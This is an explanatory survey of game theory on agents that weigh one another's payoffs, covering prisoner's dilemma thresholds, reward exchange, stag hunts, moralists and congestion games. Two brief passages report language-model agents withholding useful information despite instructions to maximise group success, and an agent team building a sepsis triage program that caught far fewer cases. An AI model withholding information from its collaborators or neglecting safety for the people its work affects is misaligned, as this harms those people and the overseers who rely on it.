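# Shared objectives and conflict: do agents that value one another's payoffs cooperate more?

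## When one agent's objective includes another's payoff

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a person, a company or a program that bids in auctions. Textbook models usually assume that agents are selfish, meaning that each one maximises its own payoff and cares what happens to others only if that affects its payoff. Real agents often have wider objectives. People care how their friends fare, companies own shares in one another, and engineers can train a software agent to maximise a score that includes other agents' results. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have all asked whether agents linked in this way have less conflict and cooperate more. They often do, but the link can also let one agent exploit another, or help a group cooperate in ways that harm everybody outside it.

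In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined two bargainers who each maximise their own utility plus the other's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". He argued that as these coefficients grow, the range of possible settlements narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. Gary Becker included a similar term in his economics of the family in the 1970s. Designers of AI agents took up the question because their agents will act for different people and interact with one another. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) criticised machine learning for concentrating on contests such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and urged researchers to study situations in which agents can gain together.

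### Payoffs, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player's payoff is what it gets from an outcome, leaving aside any concern for others. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the usual word for payoff is reward. A loss is a negative payoff. A player's objective is what it actually maximises, which for a selfish player is its own payoff.

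Instructing an agent to pursue an objective does not guarantee that it will have that objective. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight widely used language models on tasks that required information held by other agents. The agents lost nothing by sharing information, and they were instructed to maximise the group's success, but some models still withheld useful information.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Gains are measured by each player's own objective, so a change in objectives can create or remove equilibria even when every payoff stays the same.

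The standard example of conflict between individual and group is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, and A's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names: the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (S = 0). A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 when both could have had 3.

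This makes the game a social dilemma: each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) lists the inequalities that such two-player games satisfy. One is that 2R must exceed T + S. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so the pair earns a higher total when both cooperate than when only one does.

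The prisoner's dilemma is also a mixed-motive game, one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Concern for others can change behaviour only in such games. Where interests agree completely, the players already rank the outcomes alike. Where two players' payoffs always add up to zero, the other's payoff is one's own with the sign reversed, so adding half of it to one's own halves the objective and changes no choices. This restriction matters little, since pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct ways to rank the outcomes of a game with two players and two strategies each, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the vast majority contain some common interest.

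### One weight, several notations

The simplest way to link agents is to add the others' payoffs, at a discount, to an agent's own. Write pᵢ for the payoff of agent i and uᵢ for its objective:

uᵢ = pᵢ + α × (the sum of the other agents' payoffs)

The number α is the weight on others. At α = 0 the agent is selfish. At α = 1 it counts a unit of anyone's payoff exactly as much as a unit of its own. With α = ½, the objectives in the prisoner's dilemma become:

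| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector now gets more from cooperating (2.5) than from defecting (1.5). Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium either, because a player facing a cooperator still gets more from defecting (5) than from cooperating (4.5). Making it one would take a somewhat larger weight on the other player's payoff.

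The second table is an ordinary game in which a selfish player would behave just as the half-caring player does in the first. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) derives this equivalence for any weighted sum of two players' payoffs, which lets theorists reuse the tools of selfish game theory. Some kinds of concern can't be expressed this way. The paper considers a fairness-minded player who tries to minimize the gap between the two payoffs, and no fixed α reproduces that goal.

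Researchers write the weight in several ways, so the same number can mean different things in different papers. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant never changes which option is best, so we can convert between these forms by dividing each objective by the total coefficient on the agent's own payoff. The resulting coefficient on the others' payoffs is α.

In *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021), each learning agent maximises (1 − λ) times its own reward plus λ times a measure of social welfare, such as the sum of all rewards. That sum includes the agent's own reward, so the agent puts a total weight of (1 − λ) + λ = 1 on its own reward and λ on each of the others', which makes λ equal to α. This no longer holds if the designer uses the average instead of the sum. In a group of ten, an equal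 mixture of own reward and group average puts a weight of 0.55 on the agent's own reward and 0.05 on each of the others', so α is only 1/11.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the sum of all agents' payoffs to the agent's own payoff. With a multiple of 1, the agent counts its own payoff twice and everyone else's once, so α is ½. The agent approaches equal concern only as the multiple goes to infinity. They also prove that this form and three others from the literature are equivalent once their parameters are converted in this way.

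*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) develops reward exchange, in which every agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. With n agents, each receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of every other agent's reward, and dividing by s gives α = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)). For a given s, α falls as the group grows. If each agent keeps two thirds, α is ½ in a group of two but 1/20 in a group of eleven, because each agent's remaining third is split among ten recipients.

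Finally, a team reward gives every agent the same amount. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes versions that use a common reward and versions that use the average of individual rewards. Whether rewards are summed or averaged, this is equivalent to α = 1. Reward exchange gives the same result when each agent keeps only a share s = 1/n of its own reward, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends this to games with many steps.

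| Form | Objective | Weight on others (α) | Setting for α = ½ with two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plus others | own + α × others | α | α = ½ |
| Mixture with the sum | (1 − λ) × own + λ × sum | λ | λ = ½ |
| Mixture with the average | (1 − β) × own + β × average | β / (n − (n − 1)β) | β = ⅔ |
| Own plus multiple of the sum | own + a × sum | a / (1 + a) | a = 1 |
| Reward exchange | s × own + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × others | (1 − s) / (s(n − 1)) | s = ⅔ |
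| Team reward | sum or average | 1 | none |

We can check this in the prisoner's dilemma by comparing the agent's objective when it defects on a cooperator with its objective under mutual cooperation. The two values are 5 and 4.5 in the first two rows, 10/3 and 3 under the average mixture and under reward exchange, and 10 and 9 with a multiple of the sum. The ratio is always 10 to 9, so the agent makes the same choice in each case.

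### Built-in concern, transfers and stakes

Equal weights produce equal choices, but they can come about in ways that differ in who ends up holding what.

An agent's objective can include another's payoff through built-in concern. A parent has this concern for a child, and a designer can give it to a learning agent by adding a term for the other's payoff to its training score. However strong the concern is, it transfers no payoff between the agents. If A and B both have α = ½ and A defects while B cooperates, A still receives 5 and B receives 0.

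Under reward exchange with s = ⅔, the same pair of moves leaves A with 10/3 and B with 5/3. The transfer gives A exactly the same incentives as built-in concern, and also compensates B for part of the damage. Willis and colleagues give the example of villagers who log a shared forest and agree to divide part of their timber among their neighbours. Each villager then keeps less of any extra tree he fells and gets a share of what the others harvest later if the forest survives. Selfish agents can agree to such a deal, whereas they may have no reason to adopt concern for others. However, the scheme requires a currency that everyone values equally and a way to make the agreement binding.

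An agent can also hold a stake in another, as when a firm buys shares in a rival. Unlike reward exchange, a stake need not be mutual, and the buyer and seller must agree on a price. If A buys a third of B's future payoff and B buys nothing, A's α towards B is ⅓ and B's α towards A is zero.

Reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not, needs none of these links. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the partner's previous move. A player who defects against it gets 5 once and then 1 a round for as long as the defection lasts, while a player who keeps cooperating gets 3 every round. A perfectly selfish player with enough rounds ahead therefore has reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and a perfectly selfish player can also use it. Against a partner who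 always defects, a reciprocator defects too, but an agent with α = 1 keeps cooperating, because its objective is 5 if it cooperates (0 for itself, 5 for the other) and only 2 if it retaliates. Both behave the same way with a partner who cooperates, so an experimenter who wants to tell reciprocity from concern, in people or in trained models, has to vary how the partner behaves.

### What counts as less conflict

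That last case also shows why "less conflict" needs a definition. The caring agent is exploited, meaning that one agent gains at another's expense because the other cooperates or cares regardless. Yet the total payoff is 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection, so exploitation is an improvement if we judge by the total.

Studies use at least four measures: how often agents cooperate, how high their total payoff is, how often their bargains fail, and how much they harm outsiders. The first two agree in the standard prisoner's dilemma only because 2R exceeds T + S. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the pair gets a total of 7 when one defects and the other cooperates, but 6 when both cooperate. Two agents with α = 1 would then settle on one defecting and the other cooperating, so the rate of mutual cooperation would fall to zero while their total payoff rose.

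A high total can also hide a very unequal division. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a fully cooperative self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely, so long as its waiting lowers the average arrival time. In their simulations, fully social agents sometimes concentrated all the reward in a single agent. One remedy is to change the welfare function, the rule that combines several agents' payoffs into one number. Xu and colleagues replace the sum with a sum of logarithms, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma the product is 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for exploitation, so exploitation ranks below mutual defection, whereas the sum ranks it above. Any claim that concern for others "improved welfare" therefore depends on a judgement about whether exploitation is worse than mutual defection.

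Bargains can fail even when nobody is tempted to defect. In Bach or Stravinsky, a game in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Going together gives 2 to the one who gets the preferred concert and 1 to the other, and splitting up gives both nothing. With α = 1, each friend values either joint outing at 3. They no longer disagree, but neither has a reason to pick one concert over the other, so they may still end up at different concerts if they don't talk beforehand. A friend who always gives way never causes a bargain to fail, but she also never gets the concert she prefers. Few people would want such an agent to negotiate for them, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expects most users and companies to prefer an assistant that protects their interests. Du and colleagues therefore ask that agents who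 meet strangers be able to reciprocate cooperation and resist exploitation.

The other three yardsticks consider only the agents in the game. Collusion is cooperation that harms agents outside the cooperating group. Suppose the two players are sellers, "cooperate" means keeping prices high, and high prices cost buyers 5 more than low ones do. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the sellers' total from 2 to 6, but the total for sellers and buyers together falls by 1. The formula for uᵢ does not account for this, because it adds up payoffs only for the agents that the designer, the contract or the shareholder included. Dafoe and colleagues list students who share exam answers and criminals who build reputation systems on the dark web as examples of the same pattern.

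A team without internal conflict can still harm people outside it, even when no member profits. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were given two goals that no program could meet together: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less. A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and with no conflicting goals, mostly did worse on safety than a single agent. With the model Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's; with Sonnet 4.6, the share was about one point lower. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, since team members tended to keep to their own modules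 and leave dangers to the whole system for someone else to handle. They did not vary how much the agents valued one another's payoffs, so the result is only weak evidence about α. It does show that a lack of conflict within a team is not evidence that the people affected by its work are safe.

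## Theory of a single encounter: how much weight on others is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma above, α = ½ was enough to make a player cooperate with a defector, but not enough to stop them from defecting against a cooperator. We can calculate the exact weight at which each choice changes. The players meet only once, so future dealings don't affect their choices.

### Two thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

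Suppose B cooperates. If A cooperates too, both get R and A's objective is R + αR. If A defects, A gets T and B gets S, so A's objective is T + αS. A has no reason to defect as long as R + αR ≥ T + αS, which rearranges to

α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

Let α be the weight each player puts on the other's payoff relative to their own. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both players have an α of at least A's gain from defecting divided by the loss this causes B. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A gains 2 and B loses 3, so α must be at least 2/3.

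Now suppose B defects. A's objective is S + αT if A cooperates and P + αP if A defects as well, so A prefers to cooperate when

α > (P − S) / (T − P)

Here A gives up 1 and B gains 4. Mutual defection therefore stops being an equilibrium as soon as either player's α passes 1/4.

With these payoffs, it takes much less concern for the other player to make an agent exploitable than to make it trustworthy. An agent with α = 0.3 will cooperate with a defector, taking 0 so that the defector gets 5, but will still defect against a cooperator.

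When α is between 1/4 and 2/3, the players are in a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The earlier table for α = ½ is an example. Each player wants the other to give way, but would rather give way than have neither do so. This creates two equilibria, in which one player cooperates and gets a payoff of 0 while the other defects and gets 5.

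There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the probability of cooperating, which for our payoffs is (4α − 1)/(1 + α). It rises from 0 at α = 1/4 to 1 at α = 2/3. At α = ½, each player cooperates two times in three, and both defect one time in nine. Their expected total payoff is about 5.1, compared with 2 for a selfish pair and 6 for full cooperation. This weight is too small to secure cooperation, but it still produces most of the possible gain in total payoff.

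The two thresholds come in the opposite order when P − S exceeds T − R, meaning that a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by defecting against a cooperator. With R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 2, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at α = 1/3, but mutual defection remains one until α reaches 1. Between those values, the players may end up in either. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, call players in this range conditional cooperators, because they do whatever they expect the other to do. They call a player in the Chicken range a conditional defector, because it does the opposite of what it expects the other to do.

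### Measuring how hard a dilemma is

The 2/3 above is one player's gain divided by the other's loss. Apt and Schäfer use a similar ratio to find a more general measure, a game's selfishness level. This is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that, when added to every player's own payoff, makes some outcome with the highest possible total an equilibrium. To find it, they start from such an outcome and divide what a deviating player would gain by the amount the total would fall. They call this ratio the deviation's appeal factor, and the largest appeal factor is the selfishness level. In our dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. An agent that adds twice the total to its own payoff gives its own payoff a weight of 3 and the other player's a weight of 2, which is α = 2/3 again.

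Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep under reward exchange while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. In our dilemma, this level is 0.6. If each player keeps 60%, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, and keeping any more would make defection the better choice. Against a defector, the player gets 2 by cooperating (40% of the other's 5) and 1 by defecting.

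| Measure | Calculation in this dilemma | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on others (α) | gain ÷ other's loss = 2 ÷ 3 | 2/3 |
| Selfishness level | gain ÷ fall in the total = 2 ÷ 1 | 2 |
| Retained share (s) | other's loss ÷ (gain + other's loss) = 3 ÷ 5 | 0.6 |

A harder dilemma has a higher selfishness level but a lower retained share. The fairness-based objective of Xu and colleagues also has a threshold, which is a ratio of logarithms of payoffs.

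The three numbers match here partly by luck, because the tests behind them differ. Apt and Schäfer require only that full cooperation be one equilibrium, even if there are others, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be the best response to every possible move. In our dilemma, anyone with enough concern not to defect on a cooperator (2/3) has more than enough to cooperate with a defector (1/4), so the stricter test doesn't raise the threshold. In the game with the thresholds reversed, α = 1/3 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but the stricter test requires α = 1, because only then is there no reason to defect on a defector.

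Willis and colleagues defend the stricter test by arguing that players may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, or may doubt that the others will play their part. That seems right for strangers who can't talk first. But passing the test does not mean that selfish players will sign the agreement. In the version of Chicken that Willis and colleagues use, a player who thinks the other will give way expects a payoff of 4 without an agreement, but would get only 3 with one.

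The selfishness level can also make a mild problem look hopeless. Suppose two users share a resource, and each gets a payoff equal to the fraction they take multiplied by the fraction left over. Their total is highest when together they take half. If one user then takes slightly more, that user gains in proportion to the extra amount, while the total falls only in proportion to its square. The appeal factor therefore grows without bound as the deviation shrinks, and Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level is infinite. They conclude that no amount of sharing can bring the players to the best outcome, which is correct for every α below 1 but not for α = 1, where each user maximises the total and the best outcome is an equilibrium.

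The players can get very close to the highest possible total with much less weight on each other's payoffs than a perfect outcome requires. Selfish users take a third each and achieve 89% of that total. Users with α = ½ take two sevenths each and achieve 98%. (There is also a degenerate equilibrium in which both try to take everything and get nothing.) A designer who only wants a good outcome should look at how the total changes with α, since most of the benefit may come at an α far below the threshold for a perfect outcome.

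### What happens in larger groups

How the α needed for cooperation changes with group size depends on how the benefits of cooperating are shared. Apt and Schäfer study an n-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives up some payoff to give every other player a benefit. Each added player is one more person a defector harms, so the necessary α falls as the group grows. Willis and colleagues study a version in which each cooperator creates a fixed total benefit that is divided among the other players. The harm from defecting is then the same in a group of any size, and so is the necessary α.

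Experimental economists more often use the public goods game. Each player puts some money into a pot, the organiser multiplies the pot by a factor m, which is above 1 but below the number of players, and all players split the result equally. A player who holds back one unit saves 1 and loses m/n, a gain of 1 − m/n. The others together lose m(n − 1)/n. Dividing the gain by the loss gives

α ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

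The weight needed on others' payoffs rises with n but never exceeds 1/m. It rises because a contributor gets back m/n of each contribution, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

For a fair comparison, the numbers below make all three games equally hard for two players:

| What one player's cooperation does | 2 players | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, gives 3 to each other player | α = 0.33, s = 0.75 | α = 0.04, s = 0.75 | α = 0.003, s = 0.75 |
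| Costs 1, gives the others 3 in total | α = 0.33, s = 0.75 | α = 0.33, s = 0.25 | α = 0.33, s = 0.03 |
| Puts 1 into a public good with m = 1.5 | α = 0.33, s = 0.75 | α = 0.63, s = 0.15 | α = 0.66, s = 0.015 |

How demanding the requirement looks depends heavily on the measure. Training agents to contribute to the public good takes only twice as much weight on others for a hundred agents as for two. But to get the same result by contract, a hundred villagers must each give up 98.5% of their income, though each also receives a share of everyone else's.

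Willis and colleagues show that directing transfers to particular players can sometimes avoid this. In their example, the players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. If each player divides its transfers equally among everyone, most of them go to players who don't affect its payoff. If each player instead pays only the neighbour whose cooperation it relies on, everyone can keep 75%, however large the ring is. The general self-interest level is their term for the best result that any pattern of transfers can achieve. Directing transfers doesn't help in the second row of the table, where every player depends equally on all the others.

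### When the bad equilibrium survives

Making cooperation an equilibrium does not remove the other equilibria, and it can add many more. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Selfish players want to undercut each other by one, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

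Undercutting from 100 to 99 gains a player 1 and costs the other 3, so naming 100 together is an equilibrium once α reaches 1/3. But the same calculation applies to 99, 98 and every number down to 3. Concern for the other player also gives neither player a reason to leave the original equilibrium at 2, since naming a higher number only transfers 2 units to the other player. With α between 1/3 and 1, the game therefore has 99 equilibria instead of one. Apt and Schäfer considered a measure requiring every equilibrium to be good, but dropped it because its value was so often infinite.

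The stag hunt isolates the problem. Two hunters must each choose between stag, which takes two people to catch, and hare, which anyone can catch alone:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so the selfishness level is 0. Hunting hare together is also an equilibrium, however much the players care about each other's payoffs. If B is hunting hare, A would lose 3 by switching to stag and B would still get 3, so A has no reason to switch even at α = 1.

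What concern does change is how sure A needs to be of B. Suppose A thinks B will hunt stag with probability q. A's expected objective from hunting stag is 4(1 + α)q + 3α(1 − q), since a lone stag hunter's partner still gets a hare. From hunting hare it is 3q + 3(1 + α)(1 − q). Stag is the better choice when

q ≥ 3 / (4(1 + α))

A selfish hunter will hunt stag only if at least 75% confident that the partner will too. At α = 1, the threshold falls to 37.5%, because a hunter who values the partner's payoff also wants to avoid leaving the partner to hunt stag alone.

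Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, prove that this holds for a whole class of such games. In their model, players act on their beliefs about each other and revise those beliefs after each round. If both begin confident enough to hunt stag, they keep doing so, and if neither does, they settle on hare. More concern in either player enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to stag. For our game, suppose each player's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Two selfish players are then certain to end up with hare in 56% of cases. This falls to 28% if one of them has α = 1, and to 14% if both do. A selfish owner might therefore want to give its agent some concern for others, provided the agent is in a stag hunt.

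Small changes in the payoffs make a large difference to these results. In the stag hunt that Willis and colleagues use, two hare hunters get in each other's way and catch only 1 each, while one who hunts hare alone catches 3. If one of the two switches to stag, that player loses 1 and the partner gains 2, so any α above ½ removes the bad equilibrium. Concern for others can remove a bad equilibrium only if a player who switches unilaterally makes someone else better off.

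### Altruists and moralists

One candidate is a player who asks what would happen if others acted the same way. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, compare such "moralists" with altruists, who have the objective used so far. With two players, a moralist maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff given what the other does + κ × own payoff if the other did the same

The number κ (kappa) is the player's degree of morality. This formula does not include the other player's payoff. A moralist with κ = 1 might not care about the other player's welfare and still refuse to do anything that would turn out badly if both did it.

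In the stag hunt, a moralist whose partner hunts hare compares 3 for hunting hare with 4κ for hunting stag. The 4κ comes entirely from an imagined hunt in which the partner hunts stag too. It does not depend on what the partner is really doing, which is why it can pull a player out of the bad equilibrium when concern for the partner can't. Above κ = 3/4, hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Below that, morality does not always do better than altruism:

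| Degree of altruism or morality | Confidence an altruist needs to hunt stag | Confidence a moralist needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| ¼ | 60% | 67% |
| ½ | 50% | 50% |
| ¾ | 43% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0% |

The drawback of the moralist's independence is that it may act alone. A strong moralist paired with a selfish hare hunter hunts the stag and gets nothing. Alger and Weibull show that in a larger coordination game, where everyone's payoff depends on how many others follow the same norm, a lone moralist also harms the others, because the norm they have settled on loses a follower. An altruist in that position would follow the others' norm.

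On the other hand, moralists can lead a population to a better norm. Suppose a new norm is worth four times as much as the old one. A selfish person will switch once a fifth of the others have, and a person with κ above ¼ will switch even if no one else has. If a fifth of a large population are such moralists, they switch first and everyone else follows, even if the rest are purely selfish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the weights that moralists and altruists need are closer together. A moralist who meets a cooperator compares 3 for cooperating with 5(1 − κ) + κ for defecting, so κ = ½ is enough, while an altruist needs α = 2/3. This assumes that players must choose one action outright. If they can randomise, the moralist is tempted to defect occasionally, since even if both did so the result would be only slightly worse than full cooperation, and the necessary κ rises to 2/3 as well. Alger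 and Weibull find that altruists and moralists with equal weights also share the same condition for the best small adjustment in games where players choose an amount, such as how much to contribute to a public good. The two types differ mainly in all-or-nothing choices such as the stag hunt. This kind of morality also requires players to have the same options, since otherwise "doing the same" has no clear meaning.

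### Unequal concern, uncertain payoffs and learning

The thresholds assume that both players care equally about each other and know it. Suppose an agent with α = ½ meets a selfish one in our prisoner's dilemma. The selfish agent always defects, and the half-caring agent prefers to cooperate with a defector, so the selfish agent gets 5 and the half-caring agent gets 0. If the half-caring agent meets one with α = 1, it defects and gets the 5 itself. Salahshour and Couzin's conditional defectors behave this way, which is a problem if an agent is meant to be moderately kind.

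Hashidate shows that when players don't know each other's α, the weight a player needs in order to cooperate depends on the probability q that it gives to the other cooperating. For our payoffs, that weight is (1 + q)/(4 − q), which is 1/4 for a player who expects defection, 3/7 for one who thinks the chances are even, and 2/3 for one who expects cooperation. Trusting the other player therefore makes it harder to cooperate in our dilemma, because a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

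In the game with the thresholds reversed, trust helps, and expectations can be self-fulfilling. Hashidate supposes that the players' weights are equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1. The same players, facing the same payoffs, all cooperate if they expect everyone to cooperate, and virtually all defect if they expect everyone to defect. Widespread defection is fragile in this example. If players expected even 1% of others to cooperate, about 1.5% would want to, and as expectations caught up, the rate would rise to 100%.

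The formulas also assume the payoffs are known, and when α is near the threshold, a small error in the payoffs can change what the agent does. A designer who believes T is 5 might choose α = 0.7, just above the threshold of 2/3. If T is really 5.5, the threshold is 0.83 and the agent defects.

Finally, players would stay at an equilibrium once there, but they may never reach it. In another of Hashidate's examples, a prisoner's dilemma with a large temptation payoff, the only symmetric equilibrium has 57% of players cooperating. If players start by expecting 50% cooperation and then keep responding to the latest rate, cooperation alternates between 64% and 50%.

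## Theory of large groups: when concern for others makes outcomes worse

In the stag hunt, two players who value each other's payoffs as much as their own can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium. In larger groups, agents with α = 1 can get stuck in situations where selfish agents do not.

Most of the theory concerns congestion games, in which many agents choose among roads, servers or machines that slow down as more agents use them. An agent's payoff is the negative of its delay, so an agent that puts weight α on others' payoffs minimises its own delay plus α times everyone else's.

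Theorists compare the total cost in equilibrium with the lowest total cost a central planner could achieve. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by that minimum, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Both are at least 1. For a class of games, such as all road networks with a certain kind of delay, each price is the highest ratio that any game in the class can reach.

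### Two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel between two towns, each too small a part of the traffic to affect the delays noticeably. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road is never slower, selfish drivers all take it, and everyone spends an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, that half would still spend an hour, but the other half would spend only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes, the minimum, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

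A driver who joins the narrow road adds a little delay for everyone already on it, and these delays add up to x hours. A driver who puts weight α on other drivers' delay therefore treats the narrow road as taking x + αx hours. Traffic settles where this equals the one hour on the wide road, at x = 1/(1 + α). With α = ½, two thirds of the drivers take the narrow road and the average travel time is just under 47 minutes, which achieves eight ninths of the possible saving. With α = 1, the drivers split evenly and the average travel time is at its minimum. A toll equal to the delay that each driver causes would produce the same even split among selfish drivers who value time and money alike.

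Concern helps in this way in every network if each agent is tiny and all have the same α. For delays that rise linearly with traffic, *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) proves that the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + 2α − α²), which falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers to 1 at α = 1. Two roads are enough to reach this bound. If the wide road takes 90 minutes and α is ½, everyone still takes the narrow road and spends an hour, although a better split would give an average of about 56 minutes. Delays that rise more steeply can make selfish traffic arbitrarily inefficient, but *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008) shows that total travel time is at most 1/α times the minimum on any network.

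### When each agent is large enough to matter

The results diverge when there are few enough agents for each one to change the delays noticeably. Concern still helps if every agent picks a single machine from the same list and delays are linear. With a common weight α, the price of anarchy is then 4/(3 + α). Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues also consider a mixed group in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), where a fraction f of the agents have α = 1 and the rest are selfish. The price of anarchy is then at most (4 − 2f)/(3 − f). The paper also uses α for this fraction, although it is a share of agents and not a weight. The bound is 1.2 if half the agents are altruists, while the price of anarchy is 1.14 if everyone has α = ½, which gives the same average concern.

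These figures are for agents that settle on definite choices. Suppose instead that ten agents each pick one of ten identical machines at random, and that a machine's delay in hours equals its number of users. The expected total delay is 19 hours, compared with 10 if they spread out. No agent can reduce the total by favouring one machine, so this is an equilibrium at any α up to 1. A way to coordinate would help these agents more than additional concern for one another.

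Concern for others can raise the price of anarchy when agents choose combinations of resources, such as routes made up of several roads. For linear delays, *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) reports that going from selfishness to equal concern raises the price of anarchy from 5/2 to 3, while the price of stability falls from 1 + 1/√3, about 1.58, to 1. Bilò gives an agent's own cost a weight of 1 − v and everyone else's a weight of v, so α = v/(1 − v), and equal concern is v = ½. In terms of α, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) and the price of stability is (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α), for α between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues mix an agent's own cost with the total cost, so their weight is already α.

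| Type of game | Measure | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny agents, linear delays | Price of anarchy | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| One machine each, linear delays | Price of anarchy | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Combinations of resources, linear delays | Price of anarchy | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Combinations of resources, linear delays | Price of stability | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Ten agents splitting fixed costs | Price of anarchy | 10 | 20 | no limit |
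| Ten agents splitting fixed costs | Price of stability (upper bound) | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |

Bilò observes that the price of stability always falls slightly more than the price of anarchy rises. This is of little use to a designer who cannot steer agents towards the best equilibrium.

### Stuck where no single move helps

Even agents who all want the lowest total delay can end up with three times the minimum. As in the stag hunt, they can reach a point where no agent can lower the total by changing alone, although several changing together would greatly reduce it.

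Chen and colleagues give an example with three agents, each of which owns a large machine and a small machine. A large machine delays each user by two hours for every agent on it, and a small machine by one hour per agent. An agent can work at home, on its own two machines, or borrow the other two agents' large machines and one of their small ones. Each agent borrows a different small machine. If everyone works at home, each agent's delay is 3 hours and the total is 9. If everyone borrows, each agent's delay is 9 hours and the total is 27.

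Here is what happens if the agents start by borrowing and go home one after another:

| Agents at home | Total delay | Next agent's delay if it keeps borrowing | Next agent's delay if it goes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 27 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 21 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | | |

A selfish agent goes home first because this saves it an hour. The others then want to leave too, and the group reaches the minimum. But the first departure also adds an hour to the others' combined delay. The total is unchanged, so an agent with α = 1 has no reason to go, and all three may stay where they are. The same problem can arise without a tie. If the small machines were 10% slower, the first move would cut the mover's delay from 9.1 to 8.2 hours but raise the total from 27.3 to 27.5, and an agent with α = 1 would not make it.

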